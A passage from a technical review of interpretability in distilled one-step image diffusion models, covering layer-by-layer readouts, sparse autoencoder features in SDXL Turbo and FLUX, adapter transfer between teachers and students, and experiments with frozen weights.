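The network receives the noise as input but has to work out the clean estimate, which it needs for every possible r. The value of r only changes the proportions of noise and clean estimate. A network that learns many different jumps could therefore work out the clean image in its earlier layers and adjust for the endpoint in its later ones.

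This formula is exact only for a jump that uses the velocity at its starting point. MeanFlow's average velocity also includes the correction term from its training identity. Only that term depends on r, so the work could still be divided in the same way. The team also considered a more general property of flow maps: jumping to a clean image and then back to noise level r should end in the same place as jumping directly to r. But this holds for any intermediate stop, so it can't explain why the layers pass through the clean image in particular.

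The coefficients at block 4 suggest a duller explanation. Suppose that block gives the same oversized velocity when r is 0.75. The decoded picture would then be

noise − 0.25·(7.04·noise − 2.18·image) ≈ −0.76·noise + 0.55·image

The last block should give 0.75·noise + 0.25·image. If the noise coefficient changes smoothly from −0.76 to 0.75, it passes through zero, where the picture looks clean. An observer would see denoising followed by renoising, even though the velocity had only shrunk to its correct size.

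The published fit covers only full jumps to a clean image, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. They predict different results when the endpoint r varies. If the network computes the clean image first, the cleanest picture should appear at about the same block whatever the endpoint. If the velocity is merely oversized, the cleanest picture should appear later as r gets smaller, because the noise cancels at a smaller excess. The noise cancels when the velocity contains four times the correct amount of noise at r = 0.75 and twice the correct amount at r = 0.5, which a shrinking velocity reaches later.

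### Replacing all the blocks with one

If the layers of a one-step model work like the steps of a diffusion model, a single block run repeatedly should replace them all. Asiimwe and colleagues tested this on a 24-block MeanFlow model by training one block that runs 24 times and receives the run's position in the sequence each time. Using only random noise and class labels, the block learned to match the original model's final image and its activations after every block.

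They scored the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality in this field. To compute it, researchers pass a large set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image classifier called Inception. They summarise the classifier's features for each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and compare the two summaries:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2·(Σ_real·Σ_gen)^½)

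Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means the two populations of images are more alike, although it doesn't guarantee that any single image looks good. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real photographs held back from training score 1.68. A 50-step model scored 2.59 in normal use and about 292 when forced to generate in one step. MeanFlow does far better in one step because it is trained to generate that way. Its largest version scores 3.43, according to *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025).

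| Original model | Parameters before and after | FID of original | FID with one shared block | FID after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow, 24 blocks | 459M → 27.6M | 4.0 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| MeanFlow, 12 blocks | 131M → 16.0M | 6.2 | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Drifting, 12 blocks | 133M → 15.8M | 1.75 | 47.1 | – |

The two 12-block models make the fairest comparison. The drifting model started out much better than MeanFlow, but its compressed student ended up three times worse than MeanFlow's. This fits the idea that MeanFlow's layers resemble one another more, though some of the gap may come from a difference in training. Activations grow about 141-fold from the first block to the last in the drifting model, against 23-fold in MeanFlow, so the team trained the drifting student to match only the direction of the activations, not their size.

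The scores after further training are much less informative about the layers, because that training can repair even a badly compressed network. It uses a method from Yang and colleagues that directly reduces the distance between generated and real images in several feature spaces, including the one used for FID. With the same method and no teacher, they turned the 50-step model that had scored 292 in one step into a one-step generator scoring 0.77. They also found that their lowest-FID models did not produce the best-looking images. The original MeanFlow model had no such training, so comparing its 4.0 with the student's 4.9 understates how much quality the compression lost. The increase from 4.0 to 11.7, before the further training, is a better guide. It suggests that one repeated block can do much, but not all, of what 24 blocks do.

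In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a shared block that did not receive its position had an FID of 45.5, compared with 21.3 for one that did. The repeated operation therefore has to change along the way, as a diffusion model's does with the noise level. On ImageNet, the team took a version with two alternating blocks that was trained to run 24 times and ran it only 12 times with larger strides. Its FID rose from 4.0 to 475, while a new version trained to run 12 times reached 5.25. This limits the analogy with time, because diffusion models can take larger steps without retraining if they use better samplers, whereas the compressed networks had to learn each stride length.

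A similar experiment from January 2026 did involve a distilled model. In *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated the 28 blocks of FreeFlow, a distilled one-step generator, as 28 time steps. They replaced the blocks with a single shared one, which reduced the parameters from 675 million to 4.3 million. The smaller model served mainly as a quick preview, screening 100 candidate noise inputs before FreeFlow generated the final image from the best one. Wei and colleagues didn't decode the layers into pictures, so their work supports the idea of repeated computation but provides little evidence about whether people can read it.

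### What an analyst can do with the pictures

For a 12-block MeanFlow model, the readout gives 12 pictures, while the sampler produces only one. An analyst can look for the block at which an object first becomes recognisable, or check whether a deformed hand was already there halfway through the network. Intermediate pictures can therefore still be obtained after distillation, contrary to the pessimistic view.

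It is less clear that distillation created this progression. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) found that representations in two ordinary multi-step diffusion transformers also go from coarse to fine with depth, as well as with falling noise. It used linear classifiers and visualisations of the activations rather than decoded pictures, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that each step of a teacher may already contain a small version of the same sequence. Decoding the layers of FLUX.1-dev, the teacher of FLUX.1-schnell, during its first step would be an easy test. If its pictures sharpen in the same way, distillation has probably extended an existing pattern, whereas pictures that stay blurred until the end would greatly strengthen the case that computation moves from steps into layers.

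An analyst also can't assume that the student's sequence matches the teacher's, and has to study the student's layers from scratch. If the teacher fixes the position of a church by step 5 of 25, the student doesn't necessarily fix it a fifth of the way through its layers. The toy student followed a different curve from its teacher, and MeanFlow's coefficients don't match any point on its own training schedule.

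A visible object at block 6 also does not prove that the later blocks use it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives the same caveat about readouts from language models that reuse their layers, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite what a readout shows. Activation patching could test whether later blocks use a church visible at block 6. An analyst would copy the activations for that part of the image into another run and see whether a church appears. Asiimwe and colleagues report no such experiments on the decoded pictures, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

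The pattern may also be missing from some of the best one-step generators. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) uses the same architecture as the drifting models and reaches an FID of 1.29, better than both drifting and MeanFlow-based models. Whether its layers can be read is an open question. MeanFlow has also changed. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) reduced the FID of the 12-block version from 6.17 to 4.09 by changing the training objective and the way the network receives its inputs. Readable layers could persist in models trained on noise levels, or they could depend on details that developers change for other reasons.

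Even clear pictures show only a small part of what the network holds. In the 12-block MeanFlow model, each patch of the image has an activation of 768 numbers, which the output layer reduces to 16. After normalisation, changes in at most 16 independent directions, about 2% of the total, can affect the readout. The rest may include information about the class, the relations between objects or the layout of neighbouring patches, none of which has to look like a picture. Sparse autoencoders work on the full activation. Surkov and colleagues used them to find distinct roles for SDXL Turbo's blocks, which a series of gradually sharpening pictures would not reveal.

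## Sparse features in one-step image models, and whether they hold in the multi-step originals

Pictures decoded from each layer can show roughly when an object appears in a one-step network, but not which features produce it. Surkov and colleagues looked for those features in SDXL Turbo by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. Many of the features also work in SDXL, its multi-step teacher, which is good evidence that a distilled image model and its teacher share internal features. The study did not test whether distillation makes the features easier to interpret.

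### Training on what each block adds

SDXL Turbo is a U-Net in which 11 transformer blocks bring in the prompt. To choose which to study, the team switched off each block in turn for five prompts and looked at how the pictures changed. The four blocks with the most effect were, in the order the network runs them, down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

Each block receives an activation vector for every position on a 16 × 16 grid and adds an update to it. The SAEs decompose only that update:

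update = activation after the block − activation before the block

A block's update contains only what that block added, while the activation after it also contains everything earlier blocks added, so an SAE trained on the activation would mix the blocks' contributions.

The team generated pictures in one step from 1.5 million captions in the LAION-COCO dataset. Each picture had 256 positions, which gave 384 million vectors per block, each 1,280 numbers long. They trained a separate SAE for each block and used it at every position. The larger dictionaries had 5,120 features, and up to 160 could be active at once. In the runs reported in detail, every feature was active at least sometimes.

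| Block | Proposed role | Explained variance, 10 active features | Explained variance, 20 active features | Change to the picture with 10 active features (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | Colour and style | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.145 |

For the last column, the team replaced the block's update with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the picture changed. The composition block had the best reconstruction, but its errors changed the picture most. A small error in composition can alter an object's shape or position, while a larger error in texture may be hard to see. Even within one network, explained variance is a poor guide to how much of the visible behaviour an SAE captures.

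### Adding a feature to part of a picture

To see what a feature does, Surkov and colleagues add its vector f to the block's update at chosen positions:

new update_ij = update_ij + A_ij·f

Here i and j give the position on the grid, and A_ij is the strength of the change there. For example, to put tiger stripes on a cat but not on its ears, they set A to a positive number over the rest of the cat and to zero everywhere else. A negative number subtracts the feature.

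They also scaled features up or down in proportion to their existing activation, which changes a feature only where it is already active. In another test, they gave the network an empty prompt and turned off all but one of a block's features to see what that feature would produce by itself.

The formula changes the original update, not the SAE's reconstruction of it. This matters because, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, swapping in an edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the SAE failed to capture. The result then combines the effects of the edit and of that loss.

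### What the four blocks do

The team examined many features on a prompt for a cinematic picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Turning off one feature in down.2.1 removed the tents, and turning off another removed the people in the background. With an empty prompt, features from this block often produced recognisable objects or scenes. The team calls it the composition block, but it also affects the subject of the picture. The project's website, EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, describes the block as determining what the picture will show. The team had GPT-4o label the block's features from example images, and the labels included kitchen interiors, eyewear and knitting yarn.

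Features in up.0.0 add local details, such as the buttons on the sloth's suit, and seem to depend on other blocks to supply suitable surroundings. Features in up.0.1 control colour, lighting and texture. With an empty prompt, they produced images that matched the word "texture" slightly better than photographs of real textures did.

The role of mid.0 is still unclear. Its features pass one test of interpretability, since each responds to something consistent, such as the left side of an animal's face or people in the background. They do poorly on a second test, whether interventions have the expected effect, because changing them does little to the picture. The team suggests that this block encodes more abstract information.

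Several measurements support these descriptions. One uses CLIP to score the similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature. The average similarity was 0.70 to 0.76 for SAE features, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons and 0.57 for unrelated pictures.

Another measurement tests whether features affect only the regions where they are active. At a strength of −10, features in the style block changed the colour of pixels inside those regions by 125 on average, on a scale that goes up to 765, and other pixels by 27. For the composition block the changes were 148 and 116, so its features affect most of the picture. (The caption of the published table has the regions the other way round, but only this reading fits the text.)

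The features aren't always active when their labels suggest they should be. For each labelled feature in the composition block, the team chose the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its label. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the resulting pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. The misses could come from the features themselves, from poor labels, or from pictures that didn't match the prompt.

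The blocks affect composition first, then detail, then style. Surkov and colleagues note that this resembles the order Zhang, Dong and colleagues found over the steps of Stable Diffusion, where layout comes before material and style. They write that in SDXL Turbo the progression happens across the layers instead of the steps. This fits the layer-by-layer denoising that Asiimwe and colleagues later saw in other one-step models, although the progression in SDXL Turbo concerns the picture's content rather than its noise.

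SDXL may already have had an order over both steps and layers. When the team added the same features to SDXL during different parts of its run, style features began to work later than composition features, which suggests that its blocks already have roles similar to those in the distilled model. Distillation may have removed the order over steps and left the order over layers as it was, rather than moving the order from the steps into the layers.

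### The editing benchmark

To measure the effects of features on a larger scale, the team built RIEBench, a benchmark that tests edits made inside the network. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute, big-eyed pig" and "a cute, big-eyed bunny". SDXL Turbo generates a picture from each prompt in four steps, starting from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the animal in each.

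Each feature then gets a score:

score = share of total activation inside the pig − share of total activation inside the bunny

The editing program adds the features with the highest scores to the bunny's run and subtracts those with the lowest. A successful edit makes the picture match the pig prompt better (measured by CLIP) while changing the rest of it as little as possible (measured by LPIPS). Changing more features, or changing them more strongly, usually improves the CLIP score but worsens the LPIPS score.

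The benchmark has nine categories: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. The team took the first 50 examples in each category and kept those where the pictures and outlines were right, which left 296 examples, with 20 to 47 per category.

They compared the SAE features with two simpler methods. One moves individual neurons. The other, plain steering, adds the block's whole update from the area inside the pig and subtracts the one from the area inside the bunny, without breaking either into features. In eight of the nine categories, SAE features matched the new prompt better for the same amount of change to the picture.

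The exception was deleting objects. In one example, the team tried to remove a laptop from in front of a lion in a suit. A common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the image, probably because the prompt still included a laptop and subtracting laptop features in one place doesn't stop the network from generating one in another.

Plain steering also worked very well, which makes the SAE result less impressive. A block's active features sum to approximately its update, so an SAE edit that moves all of them is nearly the same as steering. The advantage of SAEs is that they can move a few features and leave the others alone. This is a modest improvement for turning a bunny into a pig, but it matters much more for finding out which parts of the update make the snout.

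In the benchmark, most of the selected features for colour, material, background and style came from the style block, and most of those for the other categories came from the detail block. Few came from the composition block, which surprised the team because its features had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand. This is probably because both runs start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions already match. The score measures differences between the runs, so a feature that is equally active in both scores near zero even if it strongly affects the image.

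### Using the student's features in the teacher

Surkov and colleagues then applied the SAEs, without retraining them, to SDXL Turbo running for four steps and to SDXL running for 20. They used the dictionaries with 160 active features and measured explained variance over 100 pictures from each model. The feature maps in SDXL had four times as many positions, so the test also changed the picture size. They report that explained variance stayed high in all four blocks throughout the run, but they give the values only as curves.

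They also compared each step's list of feature coefficients with the previous step's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The similarity rose quickly and then stayed high for most of the run.

Small changes between neighbouring steps can add up to a large change over a whole run. If each step had a similarity of 0.97 with the one before, and the changes were unrelated, the first and last of 20 steps would have a similarity of about 0.56. This may explain why Lei and Yao, who compared each step of SDXL with the first, found that the main features for a concept changed considerably.

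Interventions also worked in SDXL. In 25-step runs, the team gave pirates and cats tiger texture, giraffe patterns or a cartoon look, and a user could add or remove a beard. Interventions that began later preserved more of the original picture. These were selected examples from an earlier set of SAEs with only 10 active features, so the edits and the high explained variance come from different SAEs. The team did not run RIEBench on SDXL.

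The edits in SDXL also required a change of method, because classifier-free guidance starts from the unprompted output and adds w times its difference from the prompted one. Suppose that adding a feature shifts the output of a pass by e, and that w is 5. If a researcher adds the feature to both passes, the shift cancels in the difference and the combined output moves by only e. Adding it to the prompted pass alone moves the output by 5e. Adding it to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the other gives

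−e + 5·(e + e) = 9e

Real networks aren't this linear, but the calculation explains why the tiger stripes didn't appear when the team added the feature to both passes, even at double strength. Guidance multiplied the effect of the prompt by five and left the feature's effect at its original size. For the same reason, a feature strength of 3 in SDXL is not equivalent to a strength of 3 in SDXL Turbo, which has no guidance by default. Anyone comparing how strongly the two models respond to a feature would have to correct for this.

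### Features in FLUX.1-schnell

FLUX.1-schnell is a distilled transformer, so it is a useful check on results from U-Nets. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on the updates made by layer 18 of FLUX.1-schnell in one-step generation, using a million prompts. The SAE has 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time. They then used its features in four-step runs of FLUX.1-schnell and in 25-step runs of FLUX.1-dev, a related model that needs many more steps.

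The evidence is again a set of example pictures, and the intervention was less precise than in SDXL. To get good results, the team added the feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, not just the layer where they found it. The examples therefore show that many layers of FLUX.1-dev respond sensibly to the vector, but they are weaker evidence that its own layer 18 uses the feature.

It is also uncertain whether FLUX.1-schnell was distilled from FLUX.1-dev. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes it that way, but Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, decline to treat the models as a known teacher and student because schnell's developer has not disclosed its teacher. If the two models instead have a common ancestor, shared features would still suggest common inheritance, but not necessarily that the features survived step distillation.

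Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, independently trained SAEs on FLUX.1-schnell and had more trouble. They used the full activations rather than the updates, and at first more than 99% of their features never activated. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance, because most of the variation in this model's activations lies along a few dozen directions. After the team rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30% of the features were inactive.

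The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, then judge whether the description fitted new examples. SAE features scored better than neurons. A dictionary built directly from stored activations, without training, scored about as well as the SAEs, but when the researchers inspected the features themselves, they found a clear difference that the automated score had missed. The SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, while those in the other dictionary represented colours, textures and regions.

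Their interventions depended heavily on the prompt. A feature for anime style changed the picture with the prompt "A cartoon", but not with one like "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. In seven-step runs, adding a feature at every step caused visible flaws, so in their examples they added it only during the first five. Distilled models can therefore have recognisable features that don't give reliable control.

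### Why transfer does not show that the student is easier to read

If the student began as a copy of its teacher, as students usually do, the features may transfer between the two models because training did not require them to change. In that case, SDXL already had features similar to SDXL Turbo's readable ones, and distillation did not create them.

If a dictionary works in both SDXL Turbo and SDXL, researchers can save computation by training it on Turbo and then using it on SDXL. Collecting activations takes one forward pass per image in one-step Turbo, compared with 50 in 25-step SDXL with guidance. Sharing a dictionary makes SDXL easier to study as well, though, so it is not an advantage of Turbo's internals.

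To find out whether the student is easier to interpret, researchers would need dictionaries trained on each model. Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary on SDXL Turbo and measured how well it describes both SDXL Turbo and SDXL, but they did not train a matching one on SDXL and apply it to both. Suppose the SDXL Turbo dictionary explains 75% of the variance in SDXL. If a dictionary trained on SDXL would explain 76%, the SDXL Turbo dictionary captures nearly as much. If it would explain 90%, SDXL has much structure that the SDXL Turbo dictionary cannot describe, and SDXL may even be the easier model to reconstruct. Lei and Yao did train dictionaries on SDXL, but theirs take the step as an input, so they don't match those of Surkov and colleagues.

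Explained variance is also weaker evidence when more features are active. With 160 vectors to combine in a space of 1,280 dimensions, even an imperfect dictionary may explain much of the variance. Reconstruction with 10 active features would be a harder test, and a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the explained variance comes simply from combining so many vectors.

A rough comparison with another undistilled model shows no sign of a large advantage for SDXL Turbo. Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 active features. At the first step, when the input is pure noise as it is in SDXL Turbo, the SAEs explained 63% of the variance at the bottleneck, compared with 66.5% at mid.0 in SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo wasn't distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the models differ in other ways, so even this small gap may be unrelated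 to distillation.

*DifFRACT* comes closest to a matched comparison. It used separate dictionaries for FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev, compared them at four similar noise levels, and traced which earlier activity contributed to selected image features. In FLUX.1-schnell, the share of that contribution from the image side of the network, rather than the prompt side, rose from 10.1% at the first step to 94.6% at the last. In FLUX.1-dev, it rose from 22.1% to 93.9%.

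The same work also reports an attempt to correct a common error, in which a model asked for a white stop sign draws a red one. Suppressing a group of four features, chosen by tracing their connections, gave the requested colour in 82.1% of pictures from FLUX.1-schnell. In FLUX.1-dev, it succeeded in 81.9% of the cases where the unedited model had made the error. The two figures cover different sets of pictures, and a person judged the first while a model judged the second. They suggest that the two networks are organised similarly and that distillation did not make the features obviously easier to interpret.

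Other measurements show larger differences. Ziv and Sharif gave several models the same partly noised photographs, measured how the word "nudity" changed each model's output compared with an empty prompt, and compared the direction of that change between models. The cosine similarity was 0.30 between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and its teacher, and 0.07 between FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev. It was 0.64 between FLUX.1-dev and a student they distilled from it themselves using a gentler method.

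They attribute much of the difference to guidance, which the distilled models learn to reproduce in a single pass. Raising the guidance setting in FLUX.1-dev from 1 to 3.5 made the change in the output 3.6 times larger, without any distillation. They tested one concept and measured only outputs, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that SDXL and SDXL Turbo share internal features. But it shows that a prompt can affect a student and its teacher quite differently, and that a fair comparison has to control for guidance as well as the number of steps.

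### The random-network objection

Even with a matching SAE for the teacher, researchers would need a trustworthy way to score the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a popular scoring method on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on normal models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then described each feature from examples and tried to recognise where the feature was active using that description.

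For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. Replacing the input with noise that carried no consistent information about the words lowered the scores almost to chance. This suggests that random layers can preserve enough structure from their input for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe. A feature that responds to one word gets a high score, even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

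Heap and colleagues argue that an average interpretability score can miss a difference between trained and random models. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. In smaller models the trained versions also scored better, and the paper does not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

The same problem could affect image models. The prompt reaches SDXL Turbo through a trained text encoder, so even a U-Net with random weights might have a feature that responds whenever the prompt mentions a kitchen. The pictures that normally go with those prompts would look alike, so the feature would seem specific. Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons and with unrelated pictures, but not with features from a randomised network. Shabalin and colleagues raise this concern about their own automated labels,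 which they warn may reflect simple properties such as colour.

A randomised U-Net would not produce recognisable pictures, so researchers could record its activations for a set of prompts and label its features using the pictures that the intact model generates from the same prompts and noise. If those features scored as well as the trained network's, the score would mostly measure information from the prompt.

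This objection applies less to the interventions, since adding a vector to a random network would not put stripes on a cat. But the interventions don't show that the SAE has found the features the network normally uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted parts of the SAE to random or nearly random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

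Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features at each position like the SAEs used on SDXL Turbo, recovered 43%, and the features it missed were mostly rare. SAEs trained on a student and its teacher could therefore explain the same share of variance but capture very different fractions of what each network represents.

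A comparison of SDXL and SDXL Turbo would need randomised copies of both models, and SAEs with random parts for each. The relevant measure is how far each model scores above its own random versions. If SDXL Turbo scored 0.05 higher than SDXL, but a randomised SDXL Turbo also scored 0.05 higher than a randomised SDXL, the difference could come from picture size, noise level or the scale of the weights. It would not be evidence that distillation had produced more readable features.

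## How much of the teacher's concepts and weights survives distillation

Moving a dictionary from SDXL Turbo to SDXL carries knowledge from student to teacher. Engineers more often want the reverse, because they have already made many small add-ons, called adapters, for the teacher and would like to use them in the student. An adapter might make a face look older or make every picture look like a crayon drawing.

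Most adapters use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original network alone and adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + s·B·A

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. Training adjusts only B and A. The number s sets the adapter's strength, so in an age adapter it controls how much the age changes.

The adapter's matrices, B and A, are fitted to the teacher's weights. If distillation had moved the concept of age to a different part of the network, the adapter would modify the wrong weights and have a different effect or none. An adapter that still works in the student is therefore evidence that the two networks handle the concept in a similar way, even if nobody can explain how.

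### Image adapters mostly carry over

In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained adapters on SDXL and applied them unchanged to four students, each distilled by a different method: adversarial (Turbo), progressive with a discriminator (Lightning), consistency (LCM) and distribution matching (DMD2). The table gives the percentage by which each adapter raised the image's CLIP score for the concept.

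| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (teacher) | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |

No adapter lost its effect when transferred from SDXL to the distilled students. The weakest transfer, the smile adapter on Lightning, had 71% of the effect it had in SDXL, and six of the 24 transfers had a stronger effect than in SDXL. Averaged over the six adapters, the effect was 29.0 in SDXL and between 25.3 (DMD2) and 29.8 (Turbo) in the students. Gandikota and Bau conclude that distillation preserves the teacher's concepts regardless of the method.

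The broad result seems right, but adapter strength varies more between students than the averages show. The same smile adapter was more than twice as strong on Turbo as on Lightning. A higher score isn't necessarily better, because it measures how far the picture moved towards the concept, not whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. It would also help to compare these scores with those of adapters trained directly on each student. If a smile adapter trained on Lightning also scored only 14, the weak result would be due to Lightning itself rather than to the transfer.

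Adapters also transferred from student to teacher, although the evidence is a set of example images. The examples don't include LCM because Gandikota and Bau had trouble training adapters on it. Yet its teacher's adapters work well on LCM, which suggests that keeping a concept and being easy to modify are separate properties.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports similar success with SDXL style adapters that were first projected into the weights of a four-step LCM student. The differences were larger when the student also had a different architecture.

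### Video adapters often fail

The evidence from video models is much less encouraging. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models*, found that adapters made for a base video model often lose their style or make objects fall apart when used with its distilled versions.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, put numbers on the problem. They took adapters for Wan2.2, a model that turns a still image into a video in 40 steps, and attached them to its four-step student. For each adapter they made 88 videos and used an automatic scorer to measure the intended effect, such as a rising camera. The share of the effect that survives is

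(student with adapter − student without) / (teacher with adapter − teacher without)

A score of 1 means that the adapter does as much in the student as in the teacher, and 0 means that it does nothing. The average over six adapters was −0.46. In other words, the typical adapter pushed the student away from the intended effect. The best of the six kept only 34% of its effect, and the worst scored −1.27. (Li and colleagues had dropped two more adapters beforehand because they barely worked in the teacher, which would have made the ratio meaningless.)

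The obvious explanation is that distillation changed the weights too much, but Wang and colleagues found that the weights had hardly changed by one common measure. They compared a small Wan model with its distilled version, FastWan, using the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into input directions V, output directions U and a strength S for each pair:

W = U·S·Vᵀ

Distillation changed the strengths by at most 0.3%. The strongest directions also stayed almost exactly where they were, while the weaker ones mixed with their neighbours. To find out what distillation did change, the team rewrote its update Δ in terms of the teacher's own directions:

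C = Uᵀ·Δ·V

Each entry C_ij gives the strength of a new connection from input direction j to output direction i. Distillation put most of its new connections among the strongest directions, whereas the adapters spread theirs widely. Where the two overlapped, they sometimes reinforced each other and overloaded the connection, and sometimes cancelled out. Wang and colleagues blame the failures on these overlaps.

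The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models and two adapters. When Li and colleagues later applied the remedy based on it to their six adapters, the average score fell from −0.46 to −0.61. They also found that the mismatch between their two models' weights was nearly the same for all six adapters, about 0.27%, so it can't explain why some adapters did much worse than others.

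Their method measures how each part of an adapter changes the student's output at its four noise levels and adjusts the parts accordingly. It raised the average to 0.13. Reducing the original adapters to 75% strength gave 0.12, though with somewhat worse video quality. Some of the loss may therefore come from adapters that are too strong for the student, and the student may still have the concepts.

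The image and video studies differ in their models, adapters and scores, so comparing them can't show why transfer works in one and not the other. But the video results do show that two networks can have nearly identical weights by a standard measure and still react very differently to the same change. Similar weights are therefore not enough to show that an explanation of the teacher applies to the student, and an analyst has to test it on the student's behaviour.

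### Freezing most of the teacher's weights

A stricter test of whether a student can reuse its teacher's parts is to stop it from changing them. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Innate One-Step Generators*, tried this after recording how strongly each layer of a U-Net responded over 256 steps. Deep layers mostly responded most strongly at the noisy beginning and shallow layers at the end, but almost all layers were active during two short periods near the start. Zheng and Yang guessed that the network already contained what it needed to make an image in one step and only had to learn to use all its layers at once.

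They therefore trained one-step students on CIFAR-10 with different parts frozen. The convolutional layers, which apply small learned filters across the image, hold 85.8% of the weights. The normalisation layers hold 7.9% and rescale the convolutions' outputs, so they can strengthen or weaken the effect of individual filters. They always left the normalisation, input and output layers trainable.

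| Frozen parts | Share of weights frozen | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.66 |
| Convolutions | 85.8% | 1.54 |
| Convolutions and attention projections | 87.9% | 1.60 |
| Convolutions, attention projections and skip layers | 91.9% | 2.51 |

Freezing the convolutions did no harm and may have helped slightly. The follow-up, *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (Zheng and Yang, 2025), reports a larger gain on small ImageNet images, where the score fell from 1.42 to 1.16 (lower is better), and a slight loss on animal faces, where it rose from 1.23 to 1.31.

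The speed of training also suggests that the student reuses what the teacher learned. With only 200,000 training images, the frozen student reached 4.12 and the unfrozen one 3.62, while models trained from scratch on the same dataset needed 100 to 200 million images. A student could hardly learn to generate images from so little training, so most of its ability must have come from the teacher's weights.

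This is close to the best case for an analyst, because a filter that responds to vertical edges in the teacher still computes the same thing in the student. Its input may have changed, though, because the earlier layers now scale their outputs differently. Explanations of single filters should therefore carry over better than explanations of how several layers work together.

This student was also unusual in taking only its starting weights from the teacher. It was trained with only an adversarial loss, using real photographs as the standard. When Zheng and Yang instead used consistency distillation, which requires the student's predictions to agree along the teacher's trajectory, freezing the convolutions made the results much worse. They conclude that a student has to change its filters to copy the teacher's individual outputs, and in the follow-up they make the stronger claim that it has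 to relearn how to generate images.

If that is right, the training objective affects whether a student reuses the teacher's components or changes them. A student trained to follow the teacher's path may have to change more of them, because it must reproduce the teacher's states in fewer passes. An adversarial student doesn't have to follow that path, so it can keep the original components. This would be surprising, because explanations of the teacher seemed most likely to apply to students that follow its path.

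It's not clear that consistency distillation rewrites the teacher's concepts. A student with 14% of its weights free may fail at it because matching a target for every image is a harder task, which needs more adjustable weights whatever the old ones contain. Also, LCM, a consistency student, had an average response of 26.8 to SDXL's adapters, higher than that of DMD2, the distribution-matching student. If consistency distillation had rewritten SDXL's concepts, adapters fitted to the old ones should have failed on LCM. Perhaps it changes many filters a little and leaves the concepts in place.

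Zheng and Yang also trained versions of the network with two to ten steps, all with the adversarial loss, and compared their images with those of the one-step version. The difference grew with the number of steps, starting from an FID of 1.78 at two steps. They take this as further evidence that networks with different numbers of steps learn different solutions, so one cannot easily imitate the other. But FID compares whole sets of images and can't show whether individual images match. The 1.78 is also hard to judge without the FID between two separately trained one-step versions, which would differ somewhat too.

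All of this work used U-Nets and images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Yang and colleagues turned a 50-step model into a one-step generator without a teacher, which suggests that multi-step transformers are good starting points too. But they didn't freeze any layers, so their result can't show which parts of the original model the new one reuses.

### Traces of the objective in finished students

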